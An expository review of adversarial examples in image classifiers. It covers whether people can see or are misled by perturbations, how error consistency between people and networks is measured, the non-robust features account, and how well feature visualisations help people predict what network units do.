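Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a preliminary sign that even eight levels can be enough to mislead people. Fort altered two pictures to mislead a robust system that combines predictions from many layers and image resolutions. When a lecture audience chose from a short list of labels, most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain. The test used only two pictures and did not compare them with the unaltered originals, so the effect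 needs to be tested in an experiment before it can be relied on.

### Why robust networks predict people's errors better

The linear account suggests an explanation. If the i-th colour value favours the correct label by an average of μᵢ and has a weight of size |wᵢ|, an attacker who can change it by ε reduces its average contribution to

|wᵢ|(μᵢ − ε)

A cue weaker than ε therefore does more harm than good in the worst case, however many pixels share it. Suppose that 10,000 values each favour "cat" by 0.01, 100 others each favour it by 0.5, and every weight is 1. On normal photographs, the weak cues contribute 100 to the score and the strong ones 50. If an attacker can change every value by eight levels, or 0.031, the weak cues contribute −214 and the strong ones still contribute 47. Adversarial training pushes a network to rely on the strong cues instead of the weak ones.

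A search can mislead an ordinary network by slightly changing thousands of weak cues that people barely notice. Misleading a robust network requires changing strong cues, such as the edge of a wing or the pattern of an eye, and people use many of these too. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' observation that adversarial training made a network's weights more localised and easier to interpret, and Salvatore and colleagues' finding that only their most robust networks produced recognisable animals from noise.

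The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because Gaziv and colleagues set the same limit for the ordinary and robust networks. More robustness doesn't always make a network better at changing people's answers, since the one they trained with a limit of 10 did so less efficiently than the one trained with a limit of 3. People needed about twice as much change as a second robust network to be disrupted equally often. The researchers do not claim that people become robust through anything like adversarial training.

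### Can people see the changes?

Attacks on image classifiers often use a limit of eight levels, on the assumption that people will not notice the changes or at least will not be misled by them. To test whether people notice, Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each had been altered. People usually missed changes of one or two levels, spotted changes of four levels more often than not, and spotted over 80% of changes of eight levels.

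A bias toward saying "yes" cannot explain the high detection rate at eight levels. Four out of five pictures in this test were altered, which could have encouraged such a bias, but the same people mostly said "no" to the smallest changes. The task did make detection easier, because each person saw the same ten photographs in five versions and could compare an altered bird with a cleaner version seen earlier.

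*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection for an attack on vision-language models. Participants knew that some pictures were altered, but identified only 27.4% of those with changes of up to eight levels and 42% of those with changes of up to 16. They also wrongly called more of the unaltered pictures altered at eight levels than at 16. If their false-alarm rate at eight levels had also been 27.4%, their d′ would have been zero, so the detection rate alone may overstate their ability to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones.

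How altered a picture looks depends on the method of attack as well as the limit. In a second test in the same paper, ten people saw pictures from four attacks, all with a limit of 16 levels, and picked the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. Every picture was altered, so these figures rank the attacks by how visible they are but don't measure how often people would notice them.

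*RAID* (2025), a collection of images altered to mislead detectors of AI-generated pictures, avoids calling its changes imperceptible. It reports a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images. The average was 0.85 for changes of up to eight levels, 0.63 for up to 16 and 0.47 for up to 32. These scores measure distortion but cannot show what people notice.

Automatic measures can be badly wrong about what people notice. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, studied six attacks that recolour a picture or regenerate parts of it, with no limit on how much the pixels can change. Earlier papers had described such attacks as imperceptible. The researchers asked 346 people to rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Unaltered photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, depending on the experiment, while the altered ones averaged between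 −0.52 and −1.69. The attack that people found most obvious got the best combined score from the automatic measures.

Fazlija and colleagues also explain that failing to find a difference does not prove a change is invisible, because a study with few participants could miss a real difference. They therefore tested whether the difference in average ratings was reliably smaller than 0.2 points, a margin they based on how much the average rating of unaltered photographs varied in their first three experiments. All six attacks failed this test. Changes of one or two levels, which people rarely detect, would need to pass a similar test before anyone could call them invisible.

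## Do shared biases explain the errors?

Wiyatno and colleagues argue that adversarial examples and human visual illusions share a mechanism. They say both shift an input away from the natural inputs a system usually handles, so that biases that usually help it cause errors. For example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks, may reflect an expectation that people acquire in surroundings full of boxes and corners.

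To conclude from this that people and networks err because they have a bias in common, one needs three premises:

1. People and networks make similar false detections.
2. The similarity is greater than the task, the images and the answer options would produce in any competent observer.
3. A common inductive bias is the best explanation of what remains.

The strangeness of the inputs does little to support the third premise, because any system that learned from ordinary photographs should do worse on strange ones, whatever its biases.

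### Which bias would it be?

Shared experience can look like a shared bias. People who have seen thousands of pictures with sky at the top, and networks trained on such pictures, may both tend to treat the top of an image as sky, even if they share no inductive bias. A network trained on upside-down photographs would presumably tend to treat the bottom as sky.

| Candidate | Errors it should cause | Could people and networks share it? |
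|---|---|---|
| Broad tuning for things that are costly to miss | More false alarms for faces or predators than for teapots | Not with ordinary classifiers, because their training penalises missing a lion no more than missing a teapot |
| Matching to templates | False alarms on noise that happens to resemble the template | Yes, but so could almost any detector |
| Natural-image statistics | Errors on pictures that break the regularities of photographs | Yes, though perhaps only through shared experience |
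| Filling in missing content | Reports of detail where there is little or no evidence | Possibly, if the network learned to predict hidden patches |
| Preference for shape or texture | Errors when the two conflict | People and many older networks have opposite preferences |

Engineers could give a network the first bias by penalizing some misses more heavily during training. Without that, the smoke detector principle cannot explain a network's false alarms, even if it explains some human ones. Filling in is a better candidate, although the recurring noise patterns in networks that predict hidden patches are not much like the illusory faces people see.

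### Texture against shape

In most photographs, an object's shape and surface texture suggest the same label. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They made them with an algorithm that repaints one picture with the textures of another. Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape about 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the figure was 22%.

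This is strong evidence against a shared preference, at least for networks of that period, but weaker evidence about what is built into them. The same kind of network chose the shape 81% of the time after it was trained on photographs repainted in the style of various paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the label. The texture preference therefore depended heavily on the training pictures.

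Newer models fit the contrast less well. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on photographs with six unusual distortions. Two of these add misleading local detail, either by rebuilding the photograph as a mosaic of unrelated pictures or by covering it with picture stickers. The best model did about as well as the best person on the mosaics and far better on the stickers. But three current vision-language models did badly on *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole. GPT-5.5 recognised 18% of the targets, GLM-5V-Turbo 28% and Qwen3.7-Plus 30%, while the two people who answered the same 60 questions averaged 67%. Two people is a small sample, and on one family of pictures in the wider test the best model scored 88%, compared with a human average of 71%.

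### Do they go wrong on the same images?

Two observers can both be right 75% of the time and fail on completely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed measuring error consistency, which is how much more often two observers succeed and fail together than their accuracies alone would predict:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

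Here p₁ and p₂ are the observers' accuracies, and c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. c_exp is the share expected from independent observers with these accuracies. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

Suppose a person is right on 80 images out of 100 and a network on 70. By chance, they should both be right on 56 and both wrong on 6, so c_exp is 0.62. If they are both right on 60 and both wrong on 10, c_obs is 0.70 and κ is 0.08/0.38, or 0.21. The highest possible κ here is 0.74, because the network must fail on at least ten images that the person gets right.

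*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. If two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. Copied answers always agree and independent answers agree at the rate c_exp, so copying a share q gives c_obs = q + (1 − q)c_exp. Substituting this into the formula for κ gives κ = q.

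On the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found an average κ of 0.331 between people, as if each person had copied about a third of another's results. κ was much lower between people and networks, at 0.068 for ResNet-50, 0.080 for AlexNet, and 0.066 for CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. But ResNet-50 and CORnet-S had a κ of 0.711 with each other. Networks of different designs apparently share far more mistakes with one another than with people.

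However, the gap between 0.07 and 0.33 overstates the difference. If shape is the correct answer, a network that prefers texture will get most of these pictures wrong. If people were right on 80% of them and a network on 20%, κ could not exceed 0.12 even if their errors overlapped as much as possible. The low values therefore largely reflect the networks' preference for texture. Black silhouettes make a fairer comparison because average accuracy was closer, at 75% for people and 54% for networks, which allows a κ of up to 0.56. On silhouettes, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet also shared more errors with people, but line drawings showed no such trend, and consistency between people and networks was close to zero.

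Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later benchmark of 52 networks and several human observers on distorted photographs. They still found that people agree more with one another than with networks, but the ranking of the networks was unreliable because every network's confidence interval overlapped its neighbours'. With 400 images, the confidence interval for a single pair of observers spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in that benchmark. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%.

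### Current models

Better accuracy has not clearly made models' mistakes more like people's. On LAION-C, the κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks, although the best models now match or beat the best people. Li and colleagues conclude that the models use different strategies from people. They may well be right, but the maximum possible κ is lower when a model is much more accurate than people, so the gap in accuracy could explain part of the difference.

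There seems to be no published κ for the newest vision-language models on individual images, but related measures also show large differences between models and people. *CogGym* (2026) compares models' answers with people's average judgements using R², the share of variation in one set of judgements that the other accounts for. On image tasks, R² was 0.45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.47 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.95 for the human reference and 0.05 for random answers, so these models capture something about how people respond. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared errors on six chart-reading tests. Every model's pattern of errors matched people's less closely than two halves of the human data matched each other.

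*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) even found that, across 19 kinds of question, the ones that were harder for people tended to be easier for 18 models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest kinds for people and the hardest for models. But this result compares whole kinds of task, many of them not visual, and a mistake in a logic puzzle is not an error of perception.

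These tests also don't measure false detection. κ ignores which wrong answer each observer gave, so if a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a lorry, they count as agreeing. κ would work better on pure noise with a yes-or-no question, because "yes" is then the only possible error. Suppose a person and a network each report a face in 10% of 1,000 noise images. By chance, both would report a face in about ten of the same images. With a κ of 0.33, they would do so in about 40. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so the evidence for the first premise mostly shows that people and networks both make false detections, not that they make the same ones.

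### How much would any competent observer agree?

A positive κ would not establish the second premise either, because the formula corrects for accuracy but not for the difficulty of individual images. Suppose any competent observer gets 95% of the clear images right but only 50% of the blurred ones, and each kind makes up half of the set. Two observers who have nothing else in common will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of the clear images and 50% of the blurred ones, which averages 70.25%. Their overall accuracy is 72.5%, so c_exp is 60.1%, and κ is 0.25. Blur alone can therefore produce a κ more than half as large as the one Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found between people. They describe consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a common strategy. The answer options can also add to the agreement, as they did when people chose labels for fooling images.

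*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) reduces the influence of competence by searching for images to which two networks confidently give different labels, such as a 3 and a 7. If both networks are good at reading ordinary digits, general competence cannot explain why people agree with one rather than the other. The networks that best predicted people's judgements included a generative component, meaning that they had learned something about what the images look like as well as how to tell the labels apart. No network predicted a person's judgements as well as other people's judgements did.

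Controversial images are good for comparing networks, but if one network matches people's judgments better than another, that doesn't show that it shares a human bias, since the other may rely on something people cannot see. The paired pictures of omelettes are better evidence for the second premise. They show a little overlap between people and ordinary networks even when competence cannot explain people's choices. The effects are larger for robust networks, which suggests that the overlap depends on how a network is trained.

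### Learning from labels that look wrong

People and networks may rely on different cues even when they give the same label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, provides some of the best evidence that networks learn from cues that people don't see.

They call a measurement f of an image a useful feature if it correlates with the correct label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other:

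average of y · f(x) > 0

The feature is robust if the correlation stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging small change δ:

average of [min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

For example, suppose a texture measurement averages +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, which makes it useful for telling them apart. It is not robust if an invisible change to the image can lower it by 0.5, because the average for cats can then fall to −0.3, which indicates "dog".

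To test whether such features are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of altered images. They took an image of, say, a dog, chose another class, such as "cat", and changed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled the image "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

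One version picked the new class at random, and the other used a fixed rule that, for instance, turned every dog into a "cat".

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

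Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the visible content of the training pictures is misleading. A person who learned from them would conclude that things that look like dogs are called cats, and would get every test photograph wrong. The network still labelled 43.7% of the test photographs correctly, so it must have learned from the small changes, and those changes must resemble something in real photographs of cats.

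The experiment also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Networks may therefore agree on an apparently absurd label because they have learned the same real regularity.

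### Replies to the experiment

Wallace objected that the new network might be learning from the first one, which had seen correct labels. The first network determined how every image was changed, so what it had learned could pass into the training set. Ilyas and colleagues accept this description but reply that the first network could pass on only information about non-robust features this way, since the visible content has the wrong label. This seems right for the fixed-rule version. For the random version, Goh found that a small amount of accuracy can come from robust features that leak in with the changes.

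Another objection is that the result does not explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran constructed examples that mislead a network without using useful non-robust features, and another network trained on them cannot learn to classify photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes and claim only that useful non-robust features are sufficient to make networks vulnerable.

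The experiment weakens the third premise without refuting it. Networks can do well on a task by using cues that people apparently ignore, so success on the same task doesn't guarantee the same bias. But the experiment concerns adversarial changes to photographs, so it provides little evidence about why a network might respond to the face-like arrangement of an electrical outlet.

### Different pictures with the same features

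In another part of the same work, Ilyas and colleagues altered an image until its features in the network's second-to-last layer matched those of an unrelated target image. With an ordinary network, the result still looked more like the starting image than the target. A picture that a person would call a frog could therefore have nearly the same features in that layer as a picture of a truck.

Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for many networks by adjusting noise until it produced matching activity to a natural image or sound at a chosen layer. People could often recognise the metamers from early layers, but those from the late layers of standard networks were frequently unrecognisable. Other networks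 often failed to recognise them too, so many of the differences that a network ignores are specific to that network. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise.

This matters for the shared-bias argument because a bias determines which differences an observer ignores as well as which patterns it reports. If people and a network had generalised from photographs in the same way, a picture that the network classifies as a truck should look something like a truck to people. The result counts against a close match between people and standard networks. They could still share a narrower bias, such as a tendency to treat two dark spots above a line as a face, even if the networks ignore many things that people notice.

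### Signal, noise or artefact?

If a network's cue predicts the label, "misperception" may be the wrong word for its response. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that researchers have been too quick to treat such cues as either random noise or real features of the world. The cues could also be artefacts, patterns that arise from the interaction between the world and the system that processes it.

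A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. It carries reliable information about where the light came from, but the scene contained no glowing disc. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. This happened nowhere else during that stay, so the aura perfectly predicted that Buckner was cycling through this forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a property of the forest.

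Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, goes further and suggests that networks' classifications of adversarial examples may be correct. He also warns against "anthropofabulation", judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. People's failure to see a pattern is poor evidence that it isn't there. Some birds, for example, have four kinds of colour receptor and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

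One objection is that a real cue can still lead to a false answer. Someone who takes a lens flare for a second sun has made a mistake, even though the flare is in the photograph. Likewise, a network that labels the altered panda a gibbon may have detected a pattern that usually accompanies gibbons, but the label is supposed to name the animal, which is a panda. Buckner replies that there is usually no fact about what artificially generated images "really" show. This reply is convincing for fooling images that began as noise, but less so for the panda, which began as a photograph.

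The concept of an artefact is also hard to define, as Buckner acknowledges. Engineers often define artefacts as unwanted products of processing, but whether a pattern is unwanted depends on the purpose. For example, a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

Buckner proposes two tests that depend less on taste. Researchers can check whether the same pattern appears with very different methods, which would make it less likely that any one method produced it. The results with five network designs partly meet this test, but all five learned from the same altered images, so an artefact of those images would affect them all. Researchers can also check whether an intervention removes the pattern without changing the thing observed. Medication that stopped the aura, for example, would not change the forest. Similarly, if a network's cue for "cat" came from the way a camera compresses fur,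 saving the photographs in another format might remove the cue without changing the cats. Buckner acknowledges that some sciences may have to accept a weaker standard than successful intervention.

### Separating a common bias from a common task

Gupta and Dobs varied the task while keeping the network's architecture the same, and the network's response to illusory faces changed. To test for a shared bias, researchers would have to vary the bias while keeping the task the same.

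*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) varies the balance between learning to separate the labels and learning what the images look like, and measures error consistency with people. It argues that a mixture comes closest to human behaviour. But it used only two training runs per setting, and its test pictures contained objects, so it does not show whether the mixture produces human-like false alarms.

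In a more direct experiment, researchers would train several groups of networks to detect faces in the same photographs. One group could learn from pictures with scrambled textures, another could also learn to predict hidden patches, and a third could receive a larger penalty for missing a face. Each group would need many networks with different random starting weights. People and networks would then answer the same yes-or-no question about the same 1,000 or more noise images, mixed with some real faces. The researchers would set each network's threshold so that its false-alarm rate matched people's, because a difference in criterion would otherwise limit κ.

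They would calculate κ on the noise images alone and compare it with the κ between people. They would also need a baseline from detectors with deliberately different biases, such as one that only compares the brightness of a few regions, to show how much agreement the images themselves produce. If every group shared about as many false alarms with people as this baseline did, the task and the images could explain the overlap on their own. If the networks that predict hidden patches were the only ones to share more, that would support filling in as a common bias, particularly if removing the patch objective reduced their agreement with people.

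## Can images made to show what a network has learned be trusted?

Comparing a network's errors with people's can show whether the two rely on similar cues, but not what a particular part of the network responds to. Researchers hope to learn this from feature visualisations, which are images optimised to activate a chosen unit strongly. In most tests so far, these images have helped people somewhat, but ordinary photographs that strongly activate the unit have helped at least as much.

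### From noise to a picture

The usual method is gradient ascent on the input. If f(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write each step as

x ← x + η∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient and η sets the size of the step.

Without constraints, this usually ends in fine-grained noise. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, some broad and some fine. Photographs consist mostly of broad waves (low frequencies), but the gradient often points strongly towards the finest ones (high frequencies). Researchers counter this in several ways.

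One method is to subtract a penalty for roughness, so that the computer maximises f(x) − λR(x), where R(x) might measure the differences between neighbouring pixels and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) points out that such penalties can also remove real detail, including edges.

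With jitter, the computer shifts the image by a few pixels at random before each step, and often rotates or rescales it too. Only patterns that activate the unit in many positions keep growing. Suppose a simple unit compares the image with a fixed template, and the computer shifts the image by zero or one pixel. Alternating bright and dark columns, each one pixel wide, cancel out because a shift of one pixel reverses them, but stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep 99.5% of their strength.

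In frequency-space optimisation, the computer adjusts the waves that make up a picture instead of its pixels. This alone doesn't change the result of plain gradient ascent. The picture changes because researchers multiply each wave by a weight w, which is larger for broad waves. Each step then changes a wave w² times as much as before, since the weight multiplies both the gradient and the resulting change to the picture. If a unit is ten times as sensitive to a fine wave as to a broad one, plain gradient ascent adds ten times as much of the fine wave. With a w of 10 for the broad wave and 1 for the fine one, it adds ten times as much of the broad wave. The picture now looks smooth, although the unit is still just as sensitive to fine detail.

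A learned image prior is a much stronger constraint. Researchers train a second network, a generator, to produce realistic images, and search only among the images it can produce. The results look realistic even for large networks, but some of what they show may come from the generator. If the generator can produce eyes only in pairs on a face, the image made for a unit that responds to a single dark circle may show a face.

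These constraints can greatly reduce the activation the search is meant to maximise. When Fel and colleagues used a standard frequency-based method to make pictures for the outputs of a vision transformer, the target score was 3.2 with jitter and similar transformations, and 12.4 without them. The higher-scoring pictures were less like photographs on both automatic measures. The main difference between making a feature visualisation and making a fooling image is therefore that researchers give up some activation to get a picture people can read.

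### DeepDream

DeepDream, a program that Google researchers released in 2015, became famous for filling photographs with dog faces and eyes. It can start from a photograph instead of noise, and it strengthens whatever a whole layer already responds to, instead of one chosen unit. If the activations in the layer are a₁, a₂ and so on, the usual aim is to increase

½(a₁² + a₂² + …)

The gradient of this sum is a₁∇a₁ + a₂∇a₂ + …, so the units that already respond most have the most influence on the next step.

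Suppose a photograph of a cloud activates a "dog" unit at 0.2 and a "bird" unit at 0.1, and each step raises both activations by half. After ten steps they are 11.5 and 5.8, so the difference has grown from 0.1 to almost 6, and a dog has appeared in the cloud. The same network and procedure would produce a bird in another cloud if its two starting values were reversed.

The images also depend on the network's training. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so a network trained on it needs many units to tell them apart, which probably explains a lot of the dogs in DeepDream's images. The constraints affect how the images look too, and Fel and colleagues trace the use of jitter to DeepDream.

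DeepDream changes the image itself, which makes it different from seeing animals in clouds, though people often compare the two. Anyone who sees a dog in a finished DeepDream picture is right that the picture contains one. But the dog depends on the starting photograph as well as the layer used to produce it, so it doesn't show that the layer mainly detects dogs.

### Where did the eyes come from?

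Eyes in a visualisation, such as the one for the supposed dog-head detector, may come from the unit, the constraints on the search (the prior) or the viewer. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Source of the eyes | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| The unit | Eyes appear under several different priors, and covering the eyes in photographs lowers the activation |
| The prior | Eyes also appear in pictures for unrelated units, and disappear when the prior changes |
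| The viewer | Other people who get no hint do not report eyes |

More than one source can contribute to what a viewer sees in these images. A unit might respond to dark circles, a prior might turn the circles into something glossy, and a viewer might then see an animal.

A unit's picture can also have very little to do with what the unit does. *Don't trust your eyes* demonstrates that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show unrelated patterns while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. Few people have a reason to do this, so it matters more whether visualisations of ordinary networks are reliable.

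### Does the network process the picture like a photograph?

If a picture made for the "cat" output contains what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat on the way to that output. *Don't trust your eyes* tests this in Inception-V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The test covers ten randomly chosen categories, with ten visualisations for each. (Even one comparison can involve 802,816 values, and comparing photographs from every pair of categories would have taken about 1,800 years.)

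For each layer, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same category, pairs from different categories, and photographs paired with visualisations of their own category. They then put the results on a common scale:

(s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

where s is the average correlation between photographs and visualisations. A value of 1 means that a cat visualisation resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does. A value of 0 means that it resembles it no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. If the correlations in some layer were 0.30 for two cats, 0.10 for a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.15 for a cat and a cat visualisation, the result would be 0.25.

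The result was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers are not very worrying, because a picture could show a cat in unusual colours. But earlier work had described some of the layers with low values as responding to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should share those parts with a photograph.

*Don't trust your eyes* concludes that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion from ten categories, one network and one way of making the pictures. The correlation also compares activations position by position. Visualisations often repeat a pattern all over the frame, which could lower the correlation even if the picture and the photograph contained the same parts. Averaging each feature over all positions before comparing would show how much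 this matters. Still, the finding is consistent with fooling images, which also reach a high score without looking like the object. The correlation also gives developers of new methods a test that doesn't depend on how good the pictures look.

### What can the maximum reveal?

Even a perfect search would find only the image that activates the unit most. How much this reveals about the unit's response to other images depends on what else the researcher knows. For example, suppose a unit receives two pixels, with brightness a and b between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It might follow either of these rules:

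unit A = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − b)

unit B = 0.01a + 0.99(1 − b)

Units A and B both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed, so their visualisations are identical. But if both pixels are white, A gives 0.99 and B gives 0.01. The visualisations show which way to change each pixel, but not how much each pixel matters.

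*Don't trust your eyes* proves a general version of this. Suppose someone knows which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly the unit responds to each. Whatever rule they use to predict its response to other images, there is another unit with the same visualisation for which the rule's worst error is at least half of that unit's range. In the worst case, they could do as well without the images by always guessing the middle of the range. They also can't be sure whether a new image will bring the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum.

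This remains true if the person knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its response never falls as pixels get brighter. If the response is convex (curves only upwards), the worst error could be smaller, but it would still be at least a quarter of the range. The pictures guarantee an exact prediction only for very simple units, such as one whose response is a straight-line function of a single input. Knowing a limit on how quickly the response can change also helps if the limit is low enough.

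Constraints on the search can make a picture either more informative or less. If the search for units A and B started from grey and limited the total change (the square root of the summed squared changes), it would change each pixel in proportion to its weight. Unit A's picture would have a bright first pixel and an almost unchanged second one, and unit B's would have the opposite. *Don't trust your eyes* makes a similar point about linear units, but real units are rarely this simple.

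The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often training produces units that have the same picture but behave differently. People might still make good predictions about typical units, and the only way to find out is to test their predictions.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

The first such test on units inside a network appeared in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Ten people saw reference images for a unit in Inception-V1, either optimised images or ordinary photographs. Nine of the images activated the unit strongly and nine activated it weakly. The participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's range, and were asked which one activated it more.

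People chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91%. Experts did no better than other people. Using units that people had picked out as especially easy to interpret did not help much either.

Signal detection theory puts these results on the same scale as earlier ones. In a choice between two images, a person compares two uncertain amounts of evidence. The difference between them varies √2 times as much as either one alone, so if p is the share of correct choices,

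d′ = √2 z(p)

and 80% correct gives a d′ of 1.19. Here d′ measures how well people can tell which image activates the unit more. The table gives d′ in brackets.

| Task | With optimised images | With photographs | With no reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | 82% (1.29) | 92% (1.99) | Close to chance |
| Two photographs, second experiment | 72% (0.82) | 91% (1.90) | – |
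| Two photographs, one reference image | 65% (0.54) | 73% (0.87) | – |
| One photograph with different parts covered | 67% (0.62) | 66–67% (0.58–0.62) | 60% (0.36) |
| Two photographs, nine networks | Lower than with photographs | About 80% (1.19) | – |

The comparison may seem biased towards photographs, since photographs resemble each other more than they resemble optimised images. The photographs may also share a background that helps people choose correctly for the wrong reason. If a unit responds to dog eyes, for instance, most of its top photographs will show whole dogs, and a person who thinks the unit detects dogs will still do well. Supporters of feature visualisation argue that optimised images avoid this problem by isolating what causes the activation.

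Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If optimised images show what causes the activation, they should give people a clear advantage in this task.

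Optimised images gave people no advantage over photographs. Each of the five groups contained 50 people, and those who saw optimised images were right 67% of the time. The groups that saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch did about equally well. People with no reference images were right 60% of the time, probably because they could guess that covering the main object would matter. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the participants, so a lack of effort or understanding doesn't explain the low scores. The squares were large, though, and a test with smaller ones might reveal an advantage.

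In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again asked people to choose between two photographs, this time for 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Optimised images helped less for every network they were tested on. The researchers made none for vision transformers because they found no method they considered sound. People did no better with larger networks or with networks trained on more data.

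Optimised images were more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version. This makes sense if adversarial training removes many of the weak cues that a search can exploit. It also fits the theory, because a robust network's response tends to change more slowly as the image changes. But photographs were far more helpful than optimised images, even for the robust network.

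A figure of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, since it comes from photographs at the two extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs and came close to chance when they were optimised images. Optimised images therefore gave people almost no help in predicting the response to photographs that activate a unit more strongly than about 99% of others do, which is the sort of failure that the theory allows.

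Some units are much easier to interpret than others, and *Don't trust your eyes* reports a possible way to predict which, based on 84 units in Inception-V1. People tended to find a unit easier when a search that started from a photograph took its first steps in nearly the same direction (the angle between steps had a correlation of −0.36 with people's accuracy). But the straightness of the whole path showed no relation to accuracy (0.02), so this is only a hint that simpler units have more trustworthy pictures.

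### Do more recognisable pictures help?

Newer methods produce pictures that are much easier to recognise. This could mean that the pictures reveal more about the unit, or only that they look better to people. MACO, a method from Fel and colleagues, separates the strength of each wave in an image from its phase, the position of its light and dark bands. It fixes the strengths at their averages over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases. People rely mostly on phase to recognise objects, so the search controls the part of the image that people notice most.

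Fel and colleagues then gave 174 people the task with two partly covered copies of a photograph. People who saw MACO's pictures predicted the network's preference better than those who saw pictures from the older frequency-based method. The older pictures had no detectable benefit over no pictures at all. MACO's pictures therefore help people make predictions, which is better evidence than a high rating would be.

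But no group in this experiment saw ordinary photographs, so the results don't show whether MACO has overcome the disadvantage of earlier methods. All the units were also outputs, which have known labels, unlike units inside the network. If a picture for the "white shark" output looks like a shark, a person will expect the activation to fall when a square covers the shark. Participants might have done just as well with the words "white shark" and no picture. Testing a group that saw only the labels would show how much the pictures added.

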